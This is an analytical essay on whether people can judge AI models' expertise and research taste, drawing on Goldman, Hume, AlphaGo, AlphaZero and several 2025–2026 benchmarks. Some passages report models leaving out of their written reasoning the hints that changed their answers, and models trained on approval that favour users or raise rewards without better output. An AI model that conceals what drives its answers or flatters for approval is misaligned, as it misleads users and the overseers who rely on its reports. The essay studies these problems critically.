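Training on human approval leaves behind the errors that people fail to notice, and people who ask about a subject they don't know will miss many of them. They may still be able to work out whom to trust. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) imagines a novice listening to two supposed experts who disagree. Goldman asks whether the novice can have good reason to believe one over the other when he has no opinions on the subject that he would rely on.

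Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a subject and can use them to answer new questions. He excludes people with practical skills, such as violinists and textile designers, so his account covers only part of what people call taste. It applies to a model that recommends a database plan, because the plan either works or fails, but not to one whose choice of colours a user happens to like.

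### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five things that might help the novice: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their competence (including credentials), signs of interests or bias, and track records. All five exist in some form for AI models, but several are less useful for judging models than for judging human experts.

A novice who can see that an argument's premises are true and support its conclusion has what Goldman calls direct justification. This is rare, because only experts can check much of what an expert claims. The novice can also watch two experts debate. If one rebuts every point and the other never manages a reply, the first probably knows more. This is weak evidence when the debaters are models, which can produce a rebuttal to almost anything. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, GPT-5 never conceded when defending a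 false answer. Goldman also warns that quick, smooth replies may come from coaching.

Agreement helps only if the second expert would have been less likely to agree had the first been wrong. Goldman's counterexample is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. When expert X endorses a claim, the odds that the claim is true are multiplied by this ratio:

P(X endorses the claim | it is true) / P(X endorses the claim | it is false)

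If Y then agrees, the novice multiplies the odds by the corresponding ratio for Y, calculated given that X has already endorsed the claim. Suppose the odds start even and each expert endorses 80 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones. X's endorsement raises the probability that the claim is true from 50 to 80 percent. Y's agreement raises it to 94 percent if Y judges independently, but leaves it at 80 percent if Y copies X. Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that agreement can add something even without independence. Still, asking the same model twice adds little, and different models may share errors because they learned from much of the same text.

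People trust credentials because established experts award them to those who have mastered a field's methods and basic facts. A model's closest equivalent is its test scores, which may mean less. Someone who passes a medical exam has usually also spent years around patients, so their score partly indicates that experience.

To illustrate bias, Goldman cites a 1999 study of cancer drug research, which found that 5 percent of company-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38 percent of those with nonprofit funding. A model's developer profits when people like its answers, so a model trained on approval may favour its user much as a paid witness favours a client. A novice can ordinarily turn to a less biased expert, but that is difficult if most developers train for approval. Goldman notes that biases affecting a whole field are especially hard for outsiders to detect.

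Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence of who is an expert. Few people today can say whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can check by looking up. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that novices don't. Models can build up a record far faster than people, because testers can give them thousands of questions in a day. But the method works only if the right answer eventually becomes plain to someone without expertise. Users can see whether an app works, but they may never find out whether a research direction that nobody pursued would have succeeded, or whether a novel is better without a scene that its editor cut.

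### Why a better judge can look worse

People with some expertise can also assess another judge by comparing that judge's opinions with their own. Goldman, following the philosopher Philip Kitcher, calls this direct calibration. Shumer did this when he praised GPT-5.3 Codex for choosing what he would have chosen. The method fails when the other judge is better than the person doing the assessing.

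Suppose a reviewer gets 80 percent of two-choice questions right, a model gets 95 percent right, and their errors are unrelated. They agree on 77 percent of the questions (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05). A second model that copied all of the reviewer's answers, including the wrong ones, would be right only 80 percent of the time, but the reviewer would prefer it because it always agrees with them. When the reviewer and the better model disagree, the model is right 83 percent of the time, but the reviewer sees every disagreement as the model's mistake.

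### Recognising an answer one could not have produced

The reviewer is more likely to recognise better judgment after seeing how the model reached its answer. Kahneman and Klein mention that Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw patterns that other grandmasters could not find, yet weaker players could see that Fischer or Kasparov was right when led through the idea. A word puzzle shows the same gap between finding an answer and recognising it. Few people can quickly name the word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket", but people readily accept "sky" when they hear it.

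Recognising the puzzle's answer is reliable because wrong answers fail at once ("sun" goes with "light" but not with "rocket"). Recognising a good chess move after being led through it is less reliable, because a good guide might make a bad move look good too. Suppose a player hears equally persuasive cases for equal numbers of strong and weak moves, and accepts 90 percent of the strong ones. An accepted move has a 60 percent chance of being strong if the player also accepts 60 percent of the weak ones, but a 90 percent chance if the player accepts only 10 percent of them. Kahneman and Klein don't say how often weaker players would accept a star's bad idea, so their observation doesn't show how well people can tell superior judgment from a convincing imitation.

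### Move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone in a largely open area on the right-hand side of the board. According to Google DeepMind (2026), professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but it proved decisive. AlphaGo won the game, and the Future of Life Institute's *The Human Dethroning Continues* reports that Lee said afterwards he had never felt he was leading. Google DeepMind also quotes him as saying he had thought AlphaGo was "merely a machine" until he saw this move.

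Go offers nearly ideal conditions for learning, with fixed rules, plenty of practice and clear results. The commentators' intuition was still wrong about a move outside their experience. If they could have vetoed AlphaGo's moves, they might have vetoed this one.

A single win is weak evidence that a move was right, though. AlphaGo might also have won with a conventional move, and DeepMind benefits from the story. AlphaGo lost one of the five games, and if it had played the odd-looking move in that game, people might now call the move a blunder. A direct test would play the game on from that position many times, both with move 37 and with the move the professionals preferred. Without such a test, the best reason to side with AlphaGo was its record of four wins in five games against Lee. Praise for the move after the game is weak evidence that people recognised its quality, because by then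 they knew who had won.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, measured whether top players could learn from a stronger judge. AlphaZero taught itself chess without human knowledge, and plays better than any person. It picks a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers compared the network's internal activity along the continuation it preferred with its activity along worse ones, and looked for simple patterns that set the two apart. Formally, a concept is a vector v with few nonzero entries for which v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at each step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activations on the better and worse lines. (The inequality is reversed for plans that avoid something.)

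The researchers kept a concept only if they could use examples to teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't yet know it. This step removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 percent of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not capture those concepts consistently better than human games did.

Four grandmasters, who all hold or have held world championship titles, each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts, without ever being told what the concepts were.

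| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, provoking Black to advance a pawn, and only then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The apparently wasted move was useful because the pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which later allowed White to give up the queen for two lesser pieces and come out ahead. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose. A strong player can confirm all of this by playing through the moves, even though AlphaZero gave no explanation.

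Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but if each concept counts as one observation, their counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is probably real, though less certain than the paper suggests. The study also had no comparison group that took both rounds without the teaching. The researchers acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves.

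The players had difficulty recognising good moves as well as thinking of them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the paper, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) note that some players mentioned AlphaZero's move but didn't choose it.

In this study, an answer was "correct" if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores show that the grandmasters came to agree with AlphaZero more often. This is an improvement because AlphaZero is a strong player, which other people had established by having it play games. If the teacher had been a weak program, the same scores would have shown the grandmasters picking up bad habits.

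It is also unclear how much of a model's judgment people could learn this way. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied another chess model that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent in the deeper layers, which drive its superior play.

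### Turning taste into reasons

Most fields have no equivalent of playing out the moves, so people who want to check a judgment need reasons for it. Interviewers drew such reasons out of the neonatal nurses. Two projects from 2026 try something similar for judgments about AI, one with the public and one with experts.

Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries for OpenAI's *CoVal* study. For each of up to 20 prompts on contested subjects, participants ranked four answers, then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. The researchers ended up with about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, and also distilled a core list of up to four compatible criteria for each prompt. For example, when a user asks whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, the core list favours citing real trials and not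 implying that poorer people are lazy.

In a follow-up, 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. In individual comparisons, people preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking more often, on about 75 percent of pairs, probably because combining rankings evens out individual disagreements.

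Written criteria therefore capture some of what people like. The rest may be disagreement, or taste that nobody put into words. Writing a criterion down lets other people challenge it. For example, one core list rewards answers that encourage parents to express unconditional love for a child regardless of sexual orientation. Anyone who thinks a model shouldn't promote this can remove the item and see whether the models' ranking changes. But the criteria describe what this crowd wanted, which may differ from what is sound. Hitzig and colleagues also warn that a model optimised for the scores could satisfy the items only superficially.

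*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning expert judgment into explicit procedures. The team adapted the interview method used with the nurses, showing senior experts real AI answers and asking what they noticed and what would have changed their minds. They used several hundred hours of interviews across several fields to write standards that other experts, and eventually an automated judge, could apply. They tested the approach on AI answers about the news.

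Two experts who had not helped write the standards applied them separately. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.83 for classifying sources, 0.72 for neutrality and 0.65 for the direction of political lean, just below the team's threshold of 0.67. An automated judge built on the standards agreed well with the experts about which sources were bad, scoring 0.79 on a similar scale. Claude Code, a coding agent that had to devise its own standards, scored 0.03, and Codex, another coding agent, scored 0.30.

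Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that capable models cannot recover expert standards unaided, but their comparison favoured their own judge. The experts counted commercial and informal sources as bad, which the unaided agents had to guess. The agents also saw none of the experts' labels, whereas the team had used a set of them to refine its judge. Even that judge's scores for an answer's overall sourcing correlated only 0.37 with the experts' scores. Narrow questions were easier to turn into rules than the overall judgment. The team works with Forum AI, which is building this kind of evaluation, so Goldman's advice about interests applies to its claims too.

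### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

The main objection to relying on people's reasons is that those reasons may not have caused their choices. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson for the point that people can't be expected to explain their own decisions accurately. The CoVal participants ranked the answers before they rated the criteria, so some may have favoured criteria that fitted their rankings. But the criteria also predicted rankings of new answers, which justifications invented afterwards would be unlikely to do.

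Models' explanations have a similar problem. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested for it in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no sign that the hint had changed it. Both models are now old, and newer ones may have different rates.

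One reply is that a reason can be good wherever it came from. If a model advises a company to keep its old database until someone has checked the new one, and explains that the company could then recover from a failed transfer, the manager can see that this is true and that it supports the advice, whether or not it played any part in producing the advice. This is Goldman's direct justification, and it makes the model's expertise irrelevant because the manager doesn't have to trust the model.

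The reply works when the manager can check the reasons and they are enough to settle the question, but often they aren't enough. A model can give four true reasons for a plan and leave out a fifth consideration that counts against it. The freelancers in the study by Recchia and colleagues became more confident in wrong answers after researching them, possibly because they kept confirming true details. A manager can partly guard against this by asking a second model, or a colleague, for the best case against the plan.

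Checking a reason on its merits also supports only the decision at hand, because a good reason may not be what drove the model's choice. A model might reject a job applicant, giving lack of experience as the reason. If experience matters for the job, the rejection may be sound. But if the decision actually depended on the applicant's name, the model may reject experienced people with similar names and give a plausible reason each time. Before handing over the next hundred decisions, an employer needs to know what drives the model's choices, and could test this by submitting the same application with more experience added, then the original with only the name changed.

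## Can agreement among experts stand in for an outcome?

People often have to decide whether to trust a judgment long before they can see how it turned out, so they usually ask other experts instead. An agreement test scores a judge by how often it matches other judges, and an outcome test scores it by what later happens. Agreement tests are faster, and they may be the only kind that produces a result in time for decisions such as which research project to start. Researchers have used several agreement tests to find out whether AI models have "research taste".

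### Hume's true judges

The classic defence of expert agreement is *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), by the philosopher David Hume. It retells a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who sample a cask of wine. One says the wine is good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other says it is good apart from a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. The key shows that both men were right, although they had disagreed about the flaw and a vote would have gone against them.

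Few works of art have anything like the key at the bottom of the barrel in Hume's wine story, which proved the tasters right. For works without such proof, Hume's standard is the "joint verdict" of true judges. A true judge has good sense and a taste delicate enough to notice small ingredients in a mixture, has practised on the kind of work in question, has compared many examples and has put prejudice aside. Hume thought such people were rare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, the standard is therefore the consensus of qualified judges over time and from many cultures, rather than the opinion of today's critics.

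Many philosophers have objected that this is circular. *Not Circular* (Windsor, 2023) quotes Peter Kivy's version of the objection: good works are those that good critics approve, good critics are those with the five qualities, and critics with the five qualities are those who approve good works. If the objection is right, nobody can identify the good critics without already knowing which works are good.

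Hume replies that whether someone has these qualities is a question of fact, which people can investigate like any other. This works well for good sense and freedom from prejudice. Windsor thinks it doesn't work for delicacy, which shows only in a person's judgments of taste, so Windsor relies on the test of time. Homer pleased readers in ancient Athens and still pleased them in eighteenth-century London, so people can identify his poems as good without first choosing the critics. General rules drawn from such works can then confirm a critic's judgment, as the key did. A critic who spots a flaw that others missed, and shows that it breaks a rule they accept, has given evidence of delicacy.

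This reply breaks the circle only if the test of time gives the right result soon enough to be useful. Caravaggio was out of favour from the mid-seventeenth century until the early twentieth, so the test would have given the wrong result for more than two hundred years. Hume also thought that poetry lasted better than theory, since Virgil had kept his readers while one admired philosopher after another had lost his authority. This is a problem for anyone who wants to apply Hume's standard to research.

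Hume allowed that people can disagree in taste without either being at fault. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and no standard can show that one of these preferences is mistaken. An agreement test counts every such difference as an error.

### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark Anthropic published in August, applies something like Hume's standard to AI safety research, the study of how to understand and reduce the risks of AI systems. It tests whether models can tell which of two research proposals is better. There were no results to score the models' choices against, so the benchmark uses the preferences of experienced researchers.

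Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them, with four researchers assigned to each question. Working alone at first, they scored each proposal from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (comparable to the work of a full-time safety researcher) and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

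Baig and colleagues measured how often a researcher's preference matched the preferences of the other pair, who had not discussed the proposals with that researcher. A researcher therefore could not raise the rate of agreement just by persuading a partner.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
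| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

(Two people choosing at random would agree 50 percent of the time.)

The paper's main result is a rise in agreement from 53 to 68 percent, but this compares all judgments before discussion with only the strongly confident ones after it. Across all judgments, discussion did not raise agreement, which went from 53 to 49 percent. Strong confidence clearly predicted agreement only after discussion and was a poor guide before it, as Kahneman and Klein would have expected. Among strongly confident judgments, agreement rose from 59 to 68 percent, but this could be chance because each figure rests on only about 60 to 75 comparisons. Still, averaging the two partners' original scores produced only 57 percent agreement, so the conversations may have done more than cancel out noise.

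A language model sorted 129 disagreements from the researchers' recorded discussions by their main cause. In 17 percent, one researcher had misread the proposal; in 6 percent, both found the text confusing; and in 9 percent, one did not know about relevant earlier work. A conversation can clear up problems like these. In another 23 percent, the researchers expected different results, for instance about how well a technique would generalise, and only doing the research could settle that.

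In 21 percent of cases, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. One researcher liked a proposal as a simple first step, while another found it unoriginal. They talked it over and kept their rankings. This looks like Hume's blameless kind of disagreement, in which neither side has a fact wrong. (The remaining cases concerned how far a proposal had to answer its question, or fitted no category.)

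For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart, and they used no proposal more than ten times. This left 92 pairs, and other researchers' scores agreed with the labels 77 percent of the time. That estimate is rough because most pairs combine proposals written for different questions, so the team often had to compare scores from two different people. Counting only researchers who had scored both proposals raises agreement to 83 percent but leaves just 50 pairs, while excluding the four most repeated proposals lowers it to about 70 percent. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so the benchmark largely reflects one person's judgment, which the others mostly share.

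Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, matching 60 percent of the labels. The others scored between 41 and 59 percent, and none was clearly better or worse than guessing. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The wording of the task also matters. For these scores, the models were asked to predict a particular researcher's verdict. When Baig and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 for its own judgment instead, its score rose from 51 to 62 percent.

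Some of the models' misses may reflect different criteria more than poor judgment. Both people and models were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. When both proposals answered the same question, the models often focused on this anyway, and hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on those pairs by 17 percentage points on average. These five models also rated which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' choices correlated much more strongly with their importance ratings (0.56 to 0.83) than the researchers' choices did (0.07 to 0.23). The researchers tended to prefer proposals that the models rated as more novel. Perhaps the models misjudge importance, or the researchers overvalue novelty. The benchmark cannot distinguish these explanations because it counts the researchers' choices as correct.

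### What agreement implies about accuracy

Suppose that every pair of proposals has a right answer, that two judges each find it with probability p, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If two judges are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both are right on 64 percent of pairs and both are wrong on 4 percent, so they agree on 68 percent, the figure for confident judgments after discussion. By the same calculation, 53 percent agreement implies that each judge is right about 62 percent of the time, and 77 percent agreement implies about 87 percent.

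Judges who are right only 20 percent of the time would also agree on 68 percent of pairs, because two people who usually pick the wrong option out of two will usually pick the same one. Agreement among experts therefore doesn't show that they do better than chance, though that is usually a reasonable assumption.

Shared errors are a more realistic problem. Both judges might follow the same fashion on 36 pairs out of 100 and toss a coin on the other 64. They would then agree on all 36 and, by luck, on about 32 of the rest, which is 68 percent again. If the fashion is right half the time, each judge does no better than guessing. If it is always wrong, each is right on only about 32 pairs.

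Unless we assume the two judges are independent, we can infer very little about their accuracy from 68 percent agreement. Out of 100 pairs, they disagree on 32. Exactly one judge is right on each of these, so they average 16 correct answers. On each of the other 68, they are either both right or both wrong, so their average accuracy could be anywhere from 16 to 84 percent.

Baig and colleagues compared researchers who had not discussed the proposals with each other, which ruled out one source of shared error. These researchers could still have shared errors for other reasons. They all came from the MATS fellowship or Constellation, a research centre, and had probably read many of the same papers. They also worked from the same instructions, which asked for preferences that an experienced researcher in the area "would agree with". Someone who followed these instructions might have held back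 a correct but unusual opinion.

A better judge can also score lower on this kind of test. If the labels are right 87 percent of the time, a model that never made a mistake would score only 87 percent.

Under the same assumptions, Fable 5's score of 60 percent means it is right about 64 percent of the time. Only about one in five of its departures from the labels would be right, so most would be bad taste. If a model were more accurate than the labels, most of its departures would be improvements. Training either model to match the labels would remove its good departures along with its bad ones. Baig and colleagues suggest using TASTE to evaluate training methods rather than to train models. That would reduce this danger but not remove it, because developers would still keep the methods that score well.

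### Citations as a joint verdict

Ten researchers can produce only a few labels, but scientists produce millions of citations. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) cite Hume's joint verdict in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* and treat citations as the scientific community's version of it. They assembled 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other. They trained models called Scientific Judge to pick the more cited paper from the titles, abstracts and dates.

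A model got credit for a pair only if it chose correctly with the papers in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25 percent. The 30-billion-parameter version scored 82.7 percent, up from 69.7 percent before training. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6 percent without that training, and with 1,000 test pairs, the 1.1-point gap between the two models could easily be chance.

Scientific Judge's training carried over to other tests. It scored 83.1 percent on papers published in 2025, after its training data ended, and 88.5 percent at predicting which of two conference submissions received higher review scores. Training also improved the models by 8 to 12 percentage points on pairs matched by author and institution or by topic, so they had not simply learned which laboratories and subjects are popular.

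A citation is closer to an outcome than a panel's opinion, because it often means somebody used the work. But researchers also discover papers through other papers' citations, so many citations are not independent judgments. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, object that citation counts reflect visibility, prestige and networks more than research quality.

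A judge that prefers the less cited paper may have poor taste, or it may have noticed something the field will take ten years to appreciate. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers become influential late. Citations have an advantage over a panel here because anyone can recount them later. If the less cited papers a judge preferred keep overtaking the others, the judge has original taste. But a recount doesn't help if a paper stays obscure because nobody reads it.

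Tong and colleagues also used a smaller version of Scientific Judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose research ideas. For each published paper, Scientific Thinker writes several follow-up ideas and the judge compares every pair of them. An idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. After training, the larger version of Scientific Thinker produced better ideas than its untrained counterpart 81.5 percent of the time, according to a majority vote of three other language models.

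Much of that gain had little to do with citations, since the ideas still won 73 percent of the time when Tong and colleagues used a judge without the citation training. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, so it is unclear whether either set would have led to better research. The reward is higher for abstracts that resemble those of highly cited papers. A better idea can raise it, but so can a fashionable topic or a sweeping promise. In RLHF, too, the reward can rise without the output getting better.

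### What researchers choose to do next

Researchers also reveal their taste by choosing what to work on. Trehan and Chopra took 19 recent machine learning papers and gave eight models each project's goal and results, along with two possible next steps, one recommended in the paper and one from a similar paper. The models saw each of 80 such pairs in both orders. Depending on the model, they chose the paper's recommendation both times for 45.0 to 67.5 percent of pairs and the alternative both times for 15.0 to 36.2 percent. For the remaining pairs, their choice changed with the order. In a small pilot, people chose the paper's recommendation in 61.1 percent of 95 answers, though each person saw the options in only one order.

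Trehan and Chopra don't count a preference for the alternative as an error, because the alternative was another team's real plan and may have been better. On 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four of the eight models consistently preferred the alternative. These preferences may reflect something the authors overlooked, or a bias the models share. The models repeatedly favoured scaling up and generalising a result when the authors wanted to refine the method or apply it.

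Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, made a similar comparison with whole research communities. They gave AI agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals, using six models. They compared these proposals with the papers that researchers in those areas published between January and August 2026. First, they compared which earlier work the proposals and papers cited. Second, they had a language model check whether the proposals and papers shared features such as a problem, an approach or a research plan, and gave rarer overlaps more weight.

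Zhong and colleagues set a human level by measuring how well the 2026 papers matched one another. The agents reached about 26 percent of that level on citations and 18 percent on ideas. They were much better at arriving at the community's problems than at its solutions. For example, one 2026 paper tackled slow loading in models made of many specialised parts by retraining the component that chooses which parts to use. One agent tackled the same problem without changing the model, by trying to predict which parts it would use. The mismatch doesn't show which solution is better.

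The human level is also low. In machine learning systems, 28 percent of the papers shared a problem with another 2026 paper, but only 4 percent shared an approach. The comparison also favours people, since someone writing in June 2026 could read what colleagues had published in January, while the agents' library included nothing published after December. Even when Zhong and colleagues made the sets of proposals up to 17 times larger, the agents' proposals still fell well short of the human level.

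Zhong and colleagues also tested whether the unmatched proposals were original or just weak. Eleven reviewers rated 96 proposals and 96 of the papers without being told which were which. Half of the proposals had a matching paper, and half of the papers had a matching proposal.

| Documents (scores from 0 to 100) | Overall rating | Expected success |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that matched a 2026 paper | 39.2 | 54.2 |
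| Proposals with no match | 37.9 | 46.6 |
| Papers that matched a proposal | 50.0 | 69.0 |
| Papers with no match | 49.0 | 72.4 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. The scores for expected success support this, but matched and unmatched proposals differ by only about one point in overall rating. The blinding was also weak. Reviewers labelled 86 percent of the proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39 percent of the papers, so reviewers who distrust AI work may have marked the proposals down. The papers also had an advantage because their authors had already done the research and had probably dropped ideas that failed.

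Expected success is still an expert's forecast. A new approach can look unlikely to work because it is new, just as move 37 looked like a mistake to professional Go commentators.

Models that matched more of the researchers' ideas did not always get higher ratings from reviewers. Llama 4 Scout, an older Meta model, matched the most human ideas but got the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few and got the highest, 46.9, close to the papers' average of 49.5. Which model agrees best with experts therefore depends on whether agreement is judged by the experts' papers or their reviews.

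Rewarding a model for matching future papers would teach it to predict what its field will publish. That takes understanding, but a proposal that duplicates a paper due out in six months is of little use. The most useful proposal might be a sound one that nobody else was going to write, and it would earn no reward. A developer could also reward unmatched proposals that reviewers like, but the model would then be training on approval again. Somebody has to carry out an unmatched proposal to find out whether it is original or merely bad.

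## What do tests against real outcomes show?

Suppose a laboratory uses an outcome test to find out whether a model or the laboratory's director chooses research projects better. Before any work begins, the laboratory records which proposal each chooses from 40 pairs, so nobody can change the choices after seeing the results. Staff then carry out both projects in each pair without knowing either choice, because they might otherwise work harder on the director's favourites. The laboratory also decides in advance how to measure success, so nobody can pick a measure to suit the results.

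If the model and the director agree on 28 pairs, only the 12 on which they disagree can show which of them is the better judge. The model would have to be right on at least 10 of those 12 for the difference to be statistically significant. The laboratory could save money by running only the 24 projects in the disputed pairs, but it would then not learn how often both judges were wrong. Even 24 research projects are expensive, which helps explain why most tests of research taste rely on other experts' judgments instead of real outcomes.

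### Research ideas before and after the work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid for 43 such projects in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*. In an earlier study, experts had rated research ideas from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet as more novel than ideas from human researchers. For the new study, researchers named topics they could work on, and each received a random idea from those topics without learning who had written it. The agent had written 24 of the ideas and people had written 19.

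The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on an idea and wrote a short paper about the results. They could adjust details of the experiments but not the central method. Then 58 reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from either, scored the papers and code.

| Average score (1–10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
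| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the work and lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas. But when each idea counts once, the final differences between the two groups could be due to chance. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas were initially overrated, but it doesn't establish that the human ideas were better.

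Before the projects were carried out, reviewers often assumed that a method would succeed. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Afterwards, they saw that some methods hardly improved on simpler ones, and they noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing needs, which almost nobody had mentioned earlier. Some AI ideas were too ambitious for a three-month project. One excited reviewers because it called for native speakers of several languages to judge the results, but the researcher who carried it out used a language model instead. Researchers replaced human evaluations in this way for six AI ideas, though leaving those ideas out did not change the conclusions.

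In most cases, scores given before the work was done were only weakly correlated with scores given afterward. Among the AI ideas, those that had sounded more exciting tended to produce less exciting papers. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark scores models against ratings that researchers give before the work is done, so a model could match those ratings without being able to tell which projects will succeed.

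Reviewers' opinions still affected the final scores, though the reviewers had results to judge by then. Researchers spent an average of 94 hours on each AI idea and 113 on each human one, which may have hurt the AI ideas or may only mean that they took less work. All the ideas concerned prompting, which is how instructions to language models are worded and arranged, and the AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The study is therefore better evidence about how experts misjudge untested ideas than about the ideas that current models propose.

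### Choosing experiments in TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark published in October, uses measured results instead of reviewers. It tests experimental taste, which Jaffe and Sherburn define as the ability to design experiments on a given problem and draw the right conclusions from them. It has eight secret tasks in AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts.

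Jaffe and Sherburn published an example task that they did not use. It starts with about 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of raw web text in nine languages, from which the participant must choose 500 million to train a small language model. The model's score depends on how well it predicts good-quality text in each language. All nine languages count equally, although the collection has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. The participant has to decide which pages are junk, how many tokens to give each language and how often to repeat the scarce Zulu text.

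A good programmer might do well at this by running more experiments, so TasteVal divides the work between two roles. The Researcher, who may be a person or the model under test, describes experiments and interprets the results. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code without knowing whether the Researcher is a person or a model. Other models read the messages between them to stop the Researcher from dictating code and the Coder from suggesting what to try. Each attempt has 40 hours of computing on one H100, a processor used for AI, and 120 hours overall. The final score comes from test data that the Researcher never sees.

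Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Twenty models released between 2023 and 2026 then attempted the same tasks, usually six times each.

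The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = computing hours the expert needs to reach a score / computing hours the model needs to reach the same score

The comparison uses the lower of the two final scores. If the expert takes all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model uses its full 40 hours to reach a score that the expert had after 10, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn combine tasks with a geometric mean, so a multiplier of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another would average to 1. (They compare the newest models with Opus 5.0, an earlier model, and convert the results into multiples of the expert standard.)

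Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 and a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, the model would need about 17 hours of computing to match what the best expert achieved in 40 hours. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, had a multiplier of 0.07. The interval for Opus 5.5 is wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and a model's multipliers on different tasks often differ by orders of magnitude.

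The comparison set the models' average results against the best expert attempt on each task, which made the experts harder to beat. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and one by an expert cost $9,123. However, the comparison may have favored Claude models, because a Claude model served as the Coder for everyone and may have understood another Claude model's instructions more easily than a person's.

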